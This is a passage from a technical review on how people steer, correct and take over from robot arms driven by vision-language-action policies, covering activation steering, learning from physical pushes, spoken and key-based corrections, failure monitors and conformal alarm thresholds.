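A probe can find a quantity in the activations without showing that it affects the movement. Häon and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly. In part of each layer, the output is a sum of fixed lists of numbers, each with a strength that depends on the input:

output = m₁·w₁ + m₂·w₂ + …

Each list w makes certain words more likely in the underlying language model. The researchers picked 10 or 20 lists whose words related to speed, such as "fast", and held their strengths m at a set value. This needs no further training.

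In simulation, the gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" lists than with the "slow" ones. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm, a UR5, with ten runs per setting. The "low" setting made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, and the "slow" setting produced slower movements, but the "high" and "fast" settings made hardly any difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified actions while a computer calculated what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show whether the real arm could finish the job at the lower speed.

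Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, point out that Häon and colleagues didn't report task success. They tried the same kind of steering on a newer version of one of the models, again in simulation. They fixed 20 "up" lists at a strength of 10, which should have made the robot carry objects higher. It carried them about 7 mm lower on two tasks and 3 mm higher on a third. Average success on eight of the ten tasks fell from 96% to 63%, and to 2% at a strength of 20. This suggests that strengths can't simply carry over from one version to the next, but it doesn't disprove the original result, because the newer model had gone through additional training.

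Tcheng and Zhu got better results when they trained a change to the model with only 256 adjustable numbers. One version raised the carrying height by 120 to 135 mm on the two tasks it was trained on, with 92% success, but success on the eight other tasks fell to 24%. Another version, scaled back to 60% strength, raised the height by only 32 mm but kept success on the other tasks at 93%. A supervisor with a "carry higher" dial would need to know the setting at which the robot starts to fail at its other tasks.

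### Steering by a measured amount

Buurmeijer and colleagues use the probe to decide how much to change. If the reading is within the desired range, they leave the activations alone. If it is too high, they add

u = (limit − reading) · W / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the toy example, the reading is 15 cm. With a limit of 10 cm, u = −5 · (3, 1) / 10 = (−1.5, −0.5). The activations become (0.5, 0.5), and the probe now gives exactly 10 cm. This is the smallest change that brings the reading to the limit. It guarantees the reading but not the actual height, since the later layers may respond differently from how the probe assumes.

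They tested the method with π0.5 on a real arm, with 50 attempts per entry in this table.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified model | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a mug of coffee by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

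The arm picked up the mug or the chosen object in every attempt, so steering didn't spoil the grasp. Buurmeijer and colleagues didn't test whether the arm could then complete the blender or oven task. They also fitted the probes to recordings of the unmodified model doing these same tasks, so a plant would have to collect and label such recordings for each preference. Fifty attempts without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of about 6%, and the researchers say their method doesn't guarantee safety.

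In simulated tests of carrying height, the robot had to either stay below 10 cm or rise above 20 cm. Probe-based steering usually achieved this while keeping task success high, but so did a simpler method, directly limiting the movement commands. A direct limit is the better choice when sensors can measure a quantity and a controller can limit it. Steering through activations is more worthwhile for choices that are hard to express as a limit, such as taking the mug by the handle.

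### Which words affect the action

A robot controlled by a VLA may move smoothly without having understood a worker's instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi examined how much the words of an instruction affect the actions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words, opposite directions, names of absent objects, or no instruction at all.

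They copied activations from one run to another to locate the effect. In the panel example, an engineer would run the model once with "move left" and once with "move right", then repeat the second run with one layer's activations copied from the first. If this noticeably changes the error in the predicted movement, that layer carries information about direction.

Replacing a direction with its opposite or leaving the instruction empty had the largest effects overall. Using synonyms or more general words had little effect and, more worryingly, so did naming objects that weren't in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. If a worker asks such a robot for a torque wrench and there is none on the bench, the robot may pick up whatever it usually picks up there.

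This seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues' result, where a wrong object name lowered the success rate to 11.5%. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Wulff and Cangelosi used the LIBERO-Long tasks, in which the scene already suggests what to do, and they think this understates the role of language. They also compared predicted movements with the original demonstrations without having a robot carry them out. The study can therefore show that a word affected the predicted movement, but not that the model interpreted the word correctly.

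It also compares two methods for inspecting VLAs. Copying activations layer by layer takes a lot of computing, so researchers often use a faster approximation. For GR00T N1.7, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and for changes of direction the methods disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. A display based on the faster method could therefore be informative on one robot and misleading on another.

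### Reading speed and arm speed

One of DeepThinkVLA's published reasoning texts has 52 words and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." An adult reads about four words a second, so reading it would take about 13 seconds. The table compares this with the roughly one second a worker needs to respond to a signal.

| What the operator has to do | Time | Travel at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text | 13 s | 3.25 m |
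| Read only the last sentence | 1.5 s | 38 cm |
| Notice a warning light and respond | About 1 s | 25 cm |

If the robot carried out ten actions a second, it would replace the text about a dozen times before the operator could finish reading it, and correcting the text would take even longer. Wu and colleagues' format is more practical because the plan changes only when a step is complete, and the next step fits on one line. A supervisor could read that line while the arm waits between steps. The worker at the panel would have to hear it, and would probably find it quicker to push the panel or say a word than to edit the line.

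Changing activations is fast enough for the robot, since Buurmeijer and colleagues' method adds about 1% to the computing time and can take effect with the next chunk. But no worker can choose new weights in the middle of a lift, so an engineer would have to prepare a few settings, such as "carry low" or "grip by the edge", and assign them to a pedal or switch. The arm might still finish the current chunk before it responds. At ten actions a second, a ten-action chunk would delay the change by up to a second, which is too long if the panel is closing on someone's hand.

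A probe could also switch on a light when it detects that the arm is about to move down, but the light would come on only one chunk ahead. An automatic stop, which some failure detectors trigger, could make better use of such a short warning.

None of these studies had an operator work beside the robot and try to read or correct it during a task. The researchers chose the texts, the settings and the desired behaviour in advance. A trial with the panel arm could compare workers who have a "carry low" pedal with workers who can only push, and record how often each group lowers the panel in time and how often the arm then drops it.

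## Correcting the robot by touch, speech and joystick

A "carry low" pedal works only if an engineer thought of the setting beforehand. Often the worker notices a problem nobody prepared for, such as a panel carried 10 cm too high to hold comfortably. They can then push the panel down, say "lower", or steer with a joystick if they have a free hand. They will have to do it again on the next panel unless the robot learns from the correction.

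### Three responses to a push

A robot arm can resist a worker's push as a disturbance or yield to it like a soft spring, but either way it returns to its old path when the worker lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that the robot should instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants and replan the rest of the task. They reason that people mostly push a robot because it is doing something wrong.

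That assumption is reasonable for someone standing beside the robot, but if a worker stumbled and pulled on the panel, the arm would also learn from that pull and keep what it learned afterwards.

### From a push to new weights

In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, turned this idea into a method that runs during the task. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost:

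cost = θ₁·Φ₁ + θ₂·Φ₂ + …

Each Φ is a feature of the path, such as its height, and each θ is the weight the robot gives to that feature. A push then has four effects:

1. The push bends the planned path. The corrected path is the planned path plus μ·A⁻¹·U, where U is the force of the push and μ sets how far the path gives way. The matrix A spreads the change smoothly along the path, which would otherwise have a kink at the point of contact.
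2. The robot computes the features of both paths.
3. It updates the weights: θ_new = θ_old − β·(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned), where β is the learning rate.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it under impedance control.

The minus sign means that a feature's weight in the cost increases if the person's correction reduced that feature. Bajcsy and colleagues use a plus sign because they write the rule for a reward instead of a cost. The rule follows from a model of the person in which a corrected path is more probable the better it serves the person's goal and the less it departs from the plan, since larger changes take more effort. Each update moves the weights in the direction that makes the observed push more probable.

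For the panel, suppose the arm's cost has two features, the panel's average height and its average distance from the worker's body. The distance weight is negative because distance lowers the cost. The worker pushes down to lower the panel by 10 cm, but also pulls it 4 cm towards themselves, as people easily do with a wide object. With β = 5, the update looks like this:

| | Height | Distance from the worker |
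|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 1.20 m | 0.50 m |
| Corrected path | 1.10 m | 0.46 m |
| Difference | −0.10 m | −0.04 m |
| Weight before | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Weight after | 1.5 | −0.8 |

The height weight rises by half, which is what the worker wanted. But the distance weight falls by a fifth, so the arm will now tend to carry the panel closer to the worker's body. Five pushes like this would bring the distance weight to zero, and the worker's distance would no longer affect how the arm moves. An engineer should therefore keep force limits and other protection separate from the weights, so that no push can change them.

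Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from a university, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. The participants corrected the robot by hand, with and without the weight update. When the robot learned, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and its path came closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without it.

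The learning robot was no easier to predict, though. One participant wrote that after a hard push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode". Second attempts went slightly better than first attempts with the robot that didn't learn, but not with the one that did. The researchers suggest that the simpler robot may be easier to get used to. The learning robot had only two features to consider in each task, speed and the one that was wrong, which made the test easier for the method.

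Instead of learning weights, a robot could update its path directly, either near the correction or over the whole path (Losey and O'Malley, 2019). But learned weights carry over to new situations, although unintended changes to them do too. In Losey and colleagues' example, a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next one. In their simulations, learning weights worked better than bending the path and almost as well as a much slower, more complete calculation.

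### One feature at a time

To reduce unintended learning, Losey and colleagues assume that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot therefore updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the table, height changed by 0.10 and distance by 0.04, so the height weight still rises to 1.5 while the distance weight stays at −1.0. If the worker also wants more distance, they can push for that a moment later, because the robot chooses again each time.

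Which feature the robot learns from a push depends on how an engineer scales the features. Losey and colleagues scale every feature from 0 to 1. Suppose the panel's height can vary by a metre but its distance from the worker by only 30 cm. A push that moves the panel 10 cm down and 4 cm closer to the worker then changes height by 0.10 and distance by 0.13, so the robot picks distance. It learns to carry the panel closer but as high as before, even though the worker mainly pushed it down. A plant could catch this by recording a few dozen ordinary pushes and checking which feature the rule picks for each.

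Corrections can also depend on each other. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticizes earlier methods for treating each push as a separate event. A worker may pull the panel back from the frame only to prepare for turning it. A robot that learns from the pull alone would conclude that the worker wants the panel further from the frame.

The robot may also have no feature for what the worker cares about. For example, the worker might push the panel to the left to avoid a wet patch on the floor. If the arm's only features are height and distance, it will attribute the push to one of them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot compares its explanations with each other without considering that they may all be wrong. If no feature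 fits the push well, the arm should probably yield and learn nothing from it. It could also ask the worker later to guide it through a few examples of the missing feature.

### Reading a brief contact

Weights can represent a worker's preferences about a path, but a worker may also push because they want the arm to stop or to do something else next. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) trained a small neural network to infer both the kind of request and its size from a brief contact. The system estimates the contact force from the torques at the arm's joints, so it needs no extra force sensor. It distinguishes five intents, and the last column of the table shows how often it recognized each one in the test.

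| Intent | What the robot does | Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Shifts the next stretch of its path but keeps the end point | 85% |
| Yield | Keeps a larger margin around the work area | 87% |
| Slow | Reduces its speed and keeps its path | 92% |
| Stop | Holds still with its motors on until someone taps it repeatedly | 89% |
| Switch | Goes to the other of two possible targets | 94% |

Song and colleagues recorded 500 contacts, each lasting 0.53 to 1.98 seconds, and held out 15% of them for testing. The system scored 0.904 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false recognitions. It scored 0.871 on 250 further contacts in rearranged workspaces. These scores come from describing each push relative to the arm's direction of travel. When the system described pushes relative to the room instead, its score in rearranged workspaces fell to 0.614.

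The system can't infer much about a person's intent from force alone. With only force and speed as inputs, the score was 0.583. It rose as the researchers added the distance to the edge of the work area, the directions of the possible targets and the place where the person touched the arm. The system still confuses "guide" with "yield" because both are sideways pushes.

The system recognized 89% of stops, so it missed about one in nine, though the exact rate is uncertain because the test contained only about 75 contacts across all five intents. Even so, a worker whose fingers are caught can't rely on it, and Song and colleagues distinguish this stop from a hardware safety stop. Errors in a guiding push matter less. The average match between the intended and inferred directions corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, which would put a 10 cm correction about 4.5 cm off to the side, but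 a worker would notice that and push again.

The team also used the system to take apart a desktop computer together with a person, but gives no success rate for this task and doesn't report how many people supplied the recorded pushes. The system doesn't adapt to individual differences in how people push. It also assumes a single contact on the arm, so a panel touching the frame while the worker pushes could cause errors.

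### Spoken corrections

A worker can't tell a robot to "use the long brackets" or "wait until I've finished this screw" by pushing it. Lagomarsino and colleagues consider language the most direct way to communicate goals, conditions and the order of events. Language is difficult for the robot to interpret because people leave things out. If a worker says "be careful with that", the robot has to infer what "that" is and what being careful would involve.

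Two systems from 2024, RT-H and *Yell At Your Robot*, let people correct a learned policy in words while it is working. A spoken correction changes the instruction, whereas the edits described earlier change the reasoning a policy writes for itself. The correction helps only if the policy responds sensibly to the new words. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) note in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* that two instructions with nearly the same meaning can lead to very different movements. For example, "bring it down" might work where "lower, please" does nothing. They also note that no wording will produce a skill the policy lacks.

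Jeong and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to give it more effective instructions. A vision-language model first describes videos of the robot frame by frame, producing a sequence of short instructions for each task. A language model writes 16 variations of each sequence, and the robot tries them. The second model then learns from the sequences that raised the success rate. During a task, it looks at the current camera image and issues a new instruction whenever the policy plans its next movements. In one demonstration, a person took a green cube back out of its basket. Without help, the policy put the cube in the wrong basket, while the second model instructed it to use the correct one.

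New words can also make things worse, so the system predicts at the start of each task whether they will help. It changes the instruction only if

predicted improvement ≥ q.

The researchers collected cases in which new words had lowered the success rate, then chose q so that the system would still have intervened in at most 10% of them. With 200 such cases, for example, at most 20 could score above q.

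| Harmful cases in which the system still changed the instruction | With q = 0 | With q set from the collected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38.9% | 9.3% |
| Real robot arm | 61.1% | 2.2% |

Being more cautious about changing the instruction made little difference to overall success. In simulation, the success rate was 70.9% when the system always changed the instruction, 75.0% with q = 0 and 76.0% with the stricter threshold. With the stricter threshold, the system also left the instruction unchanged in about a third of the cases where new words would have helped.

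"Harmful" here means only that the robot completes the task less often. A sequence of words that helps the robot finish more lifts but brings the panel closer to someone's fingers would count as harmless. The 10% limit also holds only for situations like those the researchers collected. The system decides whether to intervene from the first camera image, so it can't revise that decision if the situation changes halfway through a lift.

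In these experiments, the model chose the corrections and no operator spoke. A plant might still use such a model to translate a worker's "lower, please" into the phrase the policy responds to best. The worker would then need to hear that phrase, because otherwise a mistranslation could look like the robot ignoring them.

### Steering with a few keys

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) presents Token Steering, which lets a person guide a VLA with six keys, one for each direction. The policy generates each block of movements as a sequence of symbols, in which the first symbols describe the overall movement and the later ones add detail. When someone presses "left", the software converts a steady leftward movement into the same kind of symbols and puts a few of them at the start of the sequence. The policy then generates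 the rest, taking into account the camera images and the instruction.

The method needs no retraining, but an engineer has to choose how many symbols the person controls. Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl, told the robot to pick up "the block" without saying which one, and steered it towards one of them.

| Symbols from the person | Arm took the intended block | Straight-line distance ÷ distance travelled |
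|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

One symbol gives the person too little influence. With six, the arm tends to overshoot the block, and its path is 77% longer than a straight line. The position of the symbols also matters. With two symbols inserted later in the sequence, the arm still picked up a block, but less often the intended one. This fits the mathematics, since the first symbols describe a steady movement almost entirely.

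Steering can also correct a misunderstanding. For two of four instructions, the policy on its own always picked up the wrong block. With steering, it picked up the right one every time, and the person supplied less than a quarter of the symbols.

Seven people then used the keys for two household tasks. The first was to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time of successful attempts fell from 74 to 42 seconds. The second was to swap two sponges using an empty plate as a temporary spot. The average score, which gave a third of the points for each correct move, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The policy never finished the swap by itself because it has no memory of what it has already moved, so people kept track of the moves and left the grasping to the robot.

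Chan and Kao observed that the robot closed the drawer gently even though the keys had only one speed. They think direct control with the same keys would probably have slammed it, but they report no results comparing the two, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from combining the person with the policy and how much from just having a person there. Writing symbols one after another is also slow, and Chan and Kao suggest other types of policy for tasks that require quick movements.

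### Choosing a channel

A joystick, or any other device that indicates a direction, could replace the keys. The table compares the joystick with the other channels for the panel job. Its effort entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | Push | Spoken phrase | Keys or joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The arm yields within milliseconds; recognizing an intent may take as long as the contact, 0.5 to 2 s | A second or more to speak, plus recognition | A fraction of a second to press, then a wait for the next block of movements |
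| Precision | Centimetres, but the robot may misread the purpose | Good for objects, order and conditions; poor for distances | A direction at a set speed; the policy adds the detail |
| Effort | Low with both hands already on the panel; tiring if the arm keeps returning to its old path | Hands stay free, but noise interferes | Takes a hand and some attention |
| Persistence | Ends with the push, unless the robot learns from it | Lasts until the next instruction | Lasts for the current block of movements |

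A worker at the panel should push it to change where it goes and speak to change what happens next. Keys suit a remote operator, who can't touch the panel and has both hands free. Pushing and speaking also work well together, because a push shows how far the panel should move but not how long the change should last. The worker can specify that by adding "just this once" or "from now on".

### Learning from takeovers

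If small corrections fail, a person may take full control and do part of the task. Engineers often use such takeovers as training data. The policy learns to copy what the person did, and some methods also teach it to avoid what the robot did just before the takeover. These methods treat the robot's earlier actions as acceptable because nobody intervened.

This goes wrong when people intervene late. Suppose the arm drifts towards a pillar at 5 cm a second, and a remote operator takes over after four seconds. If the method treats only the last half second as a mistake, it treats the first 17.5 cm of drift as approved. The recording also shows how to swerve away from a pillar at the last moment, but not how to stay on course. Treating all four seconds as a mistake doesn't solve the problem, because the arm may have done many things right in that time.

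Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ask the person afterwards how late each takeover was. Level 1 is a minor mistake, level 2 a serious one that will soon lead to a crash, level 3 an emergency, and level 4 a takeover that came too late. The levels make it possible to compare stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover at level 3 and another, watched at level 3 or stricter, led to none, the first must have contained more error. From many such pairs, a model learns a cost c for each action:

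P(stretch A is worse than B) = e^(cost of A) / (e^(cost of A) + e^(cost of B)).

For example, total costs of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. The policy then learns to copy the person's actions and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere else, including those long before a takeover.

People supervised simulated cars in three traffic situations. The table shows how many runs ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

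| Training method | Motorway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the takeovers | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Also avoid the moments just before them | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Take the delay into account | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The motorway result is impressive, but it required over 2,200 takeovers. At the intersection, the difference is about as large as the variation between measurements, and the cars completed the turn no more often than with simple copying. Accurate levels also matter. When the researchers used the level they had asked the person to aim for instead of the level the person reported, 58% of the motorway runs ended early.

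A separate test measured the effect of late intervention more directly. A simulated humanoid learned by copying takeovers from an automatic expert, with the same amount of data each time. Its average score was 4,165 with early takeovers and 3,343 with late ones. Zhu and colleagues did not test a robot arm, and an arm that carries a load with a person may fail in ways that a car doesn't.

People can answer the questions after all the data has been collected, so the work need not be interrupted. A remote operator could go through the day's takeovers at the end of the shift. But the answers show when the operator reacted late. If a manager can see them, operators have a reason to report level 1 when it was level 3, and the policy will then learn from the wrong label.

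### Finding out what the robot learned

After the push in the panel example, the worker can feel that the panel is lower but not that the distance weight has gone from −1.0 to −0.8. They may discover this only when the panel comes closer on a later lift. Similarly, Bajcsy and colleagues' participants could tell that the robot had changed but not always how.

Showing the weights would help an engineer but hardly anyone else. A worker could make more use of seeing their effects, for instance a projected outline of the next path over a faint outline of the old one, or a short message such as "carrying lower and closer to you". The words "closer to you" would reveal the mistake. During the lift, the gripper could vibrate once if the arm has only yielded and twice if it has also learned something. That wouldn't show what the arm learned, but the worker would know to check the display before the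 next panel.

The worker also needs a way to undo the change. This is easy in principle with the update rule for pushes, because each push adds one adjustment to the weights, which the software can store and subtract later. The latest push is the safest to undo, since people make later corrections in response to earlier ones. Suppose the first push raises the height weight from 1.0 to 1.5, and the panel then travels too low. The worker lifts it by 4 cm, which lowers the weight to 1.3. Undoing only the first push would leave a weight of 0.8, and the arm would carry the panel higher than it did before either push.

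A policy retrained on takeovers does not store each correction separately. To undo a mistaken takeover, an engineer has to restore the previous version of the policy, or remove that takeover from the data and retrain. The plant should therefore keep old versions, and operators should be able to mark a takeover as a mistake before the next training run.

Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that how long the robot should remember a correction is an open question. A cautious default would be for the robot to forget it at the end of the lift unless the worker chooses to save it, and to store saved corrections under that worker's name. Otherwise a tall worker's preferences could still apply when a shorter colleague takes over the station, and the robot could hold the panel at the colleague's eye level.

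## When the robot asks for help and a person takes over

A worker who pushes the panel down or says "lower" has already seen what is wrong. But the person who could fix a problem is often looking elsewhere, especially if they supervise several robots. In that case the robot needs a monitor, a program that checks the robot's sensors or the policy's internal numbers for signs of failure and calls the person when it finds them.

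### Six stages and a time limit

A complete transfer of control goes through six stages:

1. The monitor raises an alert.
2. The robot enters a waiting state. The panel arm would stand still, support its share of the load and continue to accept commands, unlike after a protective stop.
3. The person works out what the robot was doing and what went wrong.
4. The person takes control, for example by holding down a switch that disconnects the policy from the motors.
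5. The person fixes the problem.
6. The person gives control back, and the policy continues from wherever the arm now is.

The person can prevent the failure only if

warning time > alert delay + time to understand + time to take control.

The warning time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which starting to act would still help.

Suppose the arm holds its end of the panel with a suction gripper, and the seal starts to leak. The grip will last another six seconds. The monitor needs one second to distinguish the leak from sensor noise. A remote supervisor then takes four seconds to turn from another screen and understand the situation, and two more to grab the joystick and hold down the switch. The supervisor therefore has control after seven seconds, one second after the panel has slipped from the gripper and left the worker holding the whole load.

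The waiting state doesn't help here, because the seal leaks just as fast when the arm stands still. It helps a lot when the arm has only lost sight of the frame, because the arm can then wait for minutes. Engineers should therefore check whether each likely failure gets worse while the arm waits. If it does, the robot needs an automatic response, such as lowering the panel onto a stand. Alternatively, a tone could alert the worker, who already has both hands on the panel and doesn't need a joystick.

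### What sets off a request for help

ThriftyDAgger, a method from 2021, uses two signals to decide when the robot should ask for help. The first is disagreement between several trained versions of the policy. If they propose very different movements, the situation is probably unlike anything in the demonstrations. The second is risk, which is high when a separate network estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task from its current position. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) classes the method as work on intervention budgets, which limit how much of a person's time the robot may use.

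In ThriftyDAgger's user study, ten people each oversaw three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Both the robots and the players did better than with earlier methods, though the sample was small. A budget based on the operator's spare time may allow fewer interventions than the robot needs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

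VLAs that generate actions symbol by symbol offer a signal that takes less computation. They assign each symbol a probability, and low probabilities might mean that the robot is having difficulty. *SAFE* (2025) tested four versions of this signal using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. The four versions were barely useful, averaging 48% to 56% on familiar tasks and 54% to 62% on new ones.

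A robot can be uncertain without being in trouble, for example when it could grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right. A robot may also fail and carry on with its task. In two of the paper's examples, the policy missed its grasp but still went on to the placing movement.

Generating ten candidate movements and measuring how much they differ worked somewhat better, but it made one VLA take about 1.5 times as long to produce its actions and another more than twice as long. *SAFE* instead proposes a detector that feeds activations from the policy's last layer into a small neural network. The network learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each failure began. When a failed run was paired with a successful one on new tasks in simulation, the detector gave the failed run the higher failure score 77% to 78% of the time on average. It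 took less than a millisecond.

### A threshold from past cases

Each of these signals is only a number, and someone has to decide how high it may rise before the robot asks for help. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of 99 successful lifts and wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful lifts. The threshold is then the k-th lowest of the 99 scores, with

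k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95,

where n is the number of past lifts and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. If the next successful lift takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in a ranking of old and new lifts together. Only five of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With fewer than 19 past lifts, the only way to guarantee 5% would be never to raise an alarm.

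*SAFE* uses a version of conformal prediction in which the threshold changes during the run. KnowNo, published in 2023, instead uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask what someone meant. A language model proposes several next steps with a probability for each, and the software keeps every step whose probability is above a threshold set from past cases. If more than one step remains, the robot asks.

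When a worker tells the panel arm to fetch "the brackets", its planner might give the long ones 55%, the short ones 40% and a box of screws 5%. If the threshold is 20%, the software keeps both kinds of bracket, and the worker has to choose between them. If the engineer has set the error rate at 10%, the options the software keeps will include the right step in at least 90% of cases. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the arm carries out the step, so it can still drop the brackets.

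Both guarantees assume that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new panel material, a different worker or a policy update can break that assumption. Even when it holds, the limit applies only on average. If one panel in ten is shiny, the alarm could go off in half of the lifts with shiny panels and in none of the others, and the overall rate would still be 5%. A limit on false alarms also doesn't determine how many real failures the monitor catches.

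Measured false-alarm rates often exceed the chosen ones. In *MOON* (2026), a study of robot navigation, thresholds meant to give rates of 10% and 7.5% gave 13.0% and 8.0%. The past cases came from scenes used in training. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds for a 5% rate and got about 7% with a simple monitor. A detector modelled on *SAFE*'s reached 26.5% on tasks it hadn't learned from.

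Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and describe uncertainty-triggered intervention as immature. Under this distinction, a conformal threshold provides statistical evidence.

### Missed failures and late alarms

A lower detection threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more good runs. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports the rates of caught failures and interrupted good runs for a detector on 2,772 recorded runs of the VLA π0.5, of which 135 failed. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

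| Threshold | Failures detected | False-alarm rate | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 2.0% | 27 | About 53 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 6.1% | About 5 | About 161 |

The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures and adds about 108 false alarms, or five for each extra failure caught.

Other detectors miss far more failures. On one of *MOON*'s two test sets, 43.7% of failures never set off an alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tries to miss fewer by combining two signals. One responds to erratic movement and reliably detects many failures, including those in which the robot behaves dangerously. The other doesn't need erratic movement, so it can respond sooner. The detector raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold, so if each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%.

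An alarm also has to come while someone can still fix the problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this in simulation by saving the complete state of the robot and scene at regular intervals, then restarting from the saved points 128,340 times. In some restarts the policy carried on. In others the robot first froze, put down anything it was holding and backed off, following a fixed recovery routine. The researchers counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from there was at least 50%.

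Of the 66 runs that one vision-language-action (VLA) model failed, 14 had a point from which the policy could still have succeeded by carrying on, and 34 had one if a fixed recovery routine was also available. The other 32 had no such point, so even a very early alarm would probably have been useless with these two responses. In the recoverable runs, the last such point typically came at step 64 of 220, but a monitor that checked whether the gripper was still moving raised its alarm at step 133 on average. A person might rescue runs that a fixed routine can't, but would also need time to understand the situation and take control.

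Accuracy figures can hide this problem. All 262 failures in these experiments ended when time ran out, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers compared only the early part of each run, the movement monitor's ROC-AUC fell from 97.9% to 63.7%. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began, on tasks the detector wasn't trained on. A plant should ask for that comparison before buying a monitor.

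An alert that names the problem could help a supervisor understand it faster. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure at its first alarm. On a real robot, the detector was right 54% to 57% of the time on familiar tasks but only 16% to 22% on new ones, about the same as guessing (20%). On a new task, the supervisor would be better off without the label, since a wrong one may lead them to look for the wrong problem.

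### What false alarms cost

When failures are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 operations and 1% of them fail. A monitor that detects 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5% raises 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. A worker who has just dismissed several false alerts in a row will probably check the next one less carefully.

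Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it pays to stop a run and start again. They measure costs in resets and count the time of a typical successful run as 0.1 resets. Their formula amounts to

break-even false-alarm rate = failures per success × average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm.

The movement monitor's break-even false-alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.079 ÷ 1.24, or about 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. Even for a detector that recognized every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would be only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the VLA and when the false alarms came.

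The result depends heavily on the harm a failure does, and here a failure wastes only time. Suppose each failure also ruins a part worth as much as one reset, and the monitor's alarms always come early enough to save the part. The break-even rate then rises to about 11%, and the same monitor is worth using. If a failure can crush a worker's finger, many more needless stops are justified.

A response with less overhead also helps. When the researchers used the same alarms to start the recovery routine instead of a reset, the extra overhead fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it was with a reset. For the panel arm, pausing to ask the worker "Is the panel straight?" would add much less overhead than carrying the panel back to the rack.

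### How people decide to step in

People also step in without an alarm. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 research staff and doctoral students supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recorded runs, each with a planned failure. They could step in once per tunnel by marking where the robot should drive next, and the researchers later simulated what would have happened.

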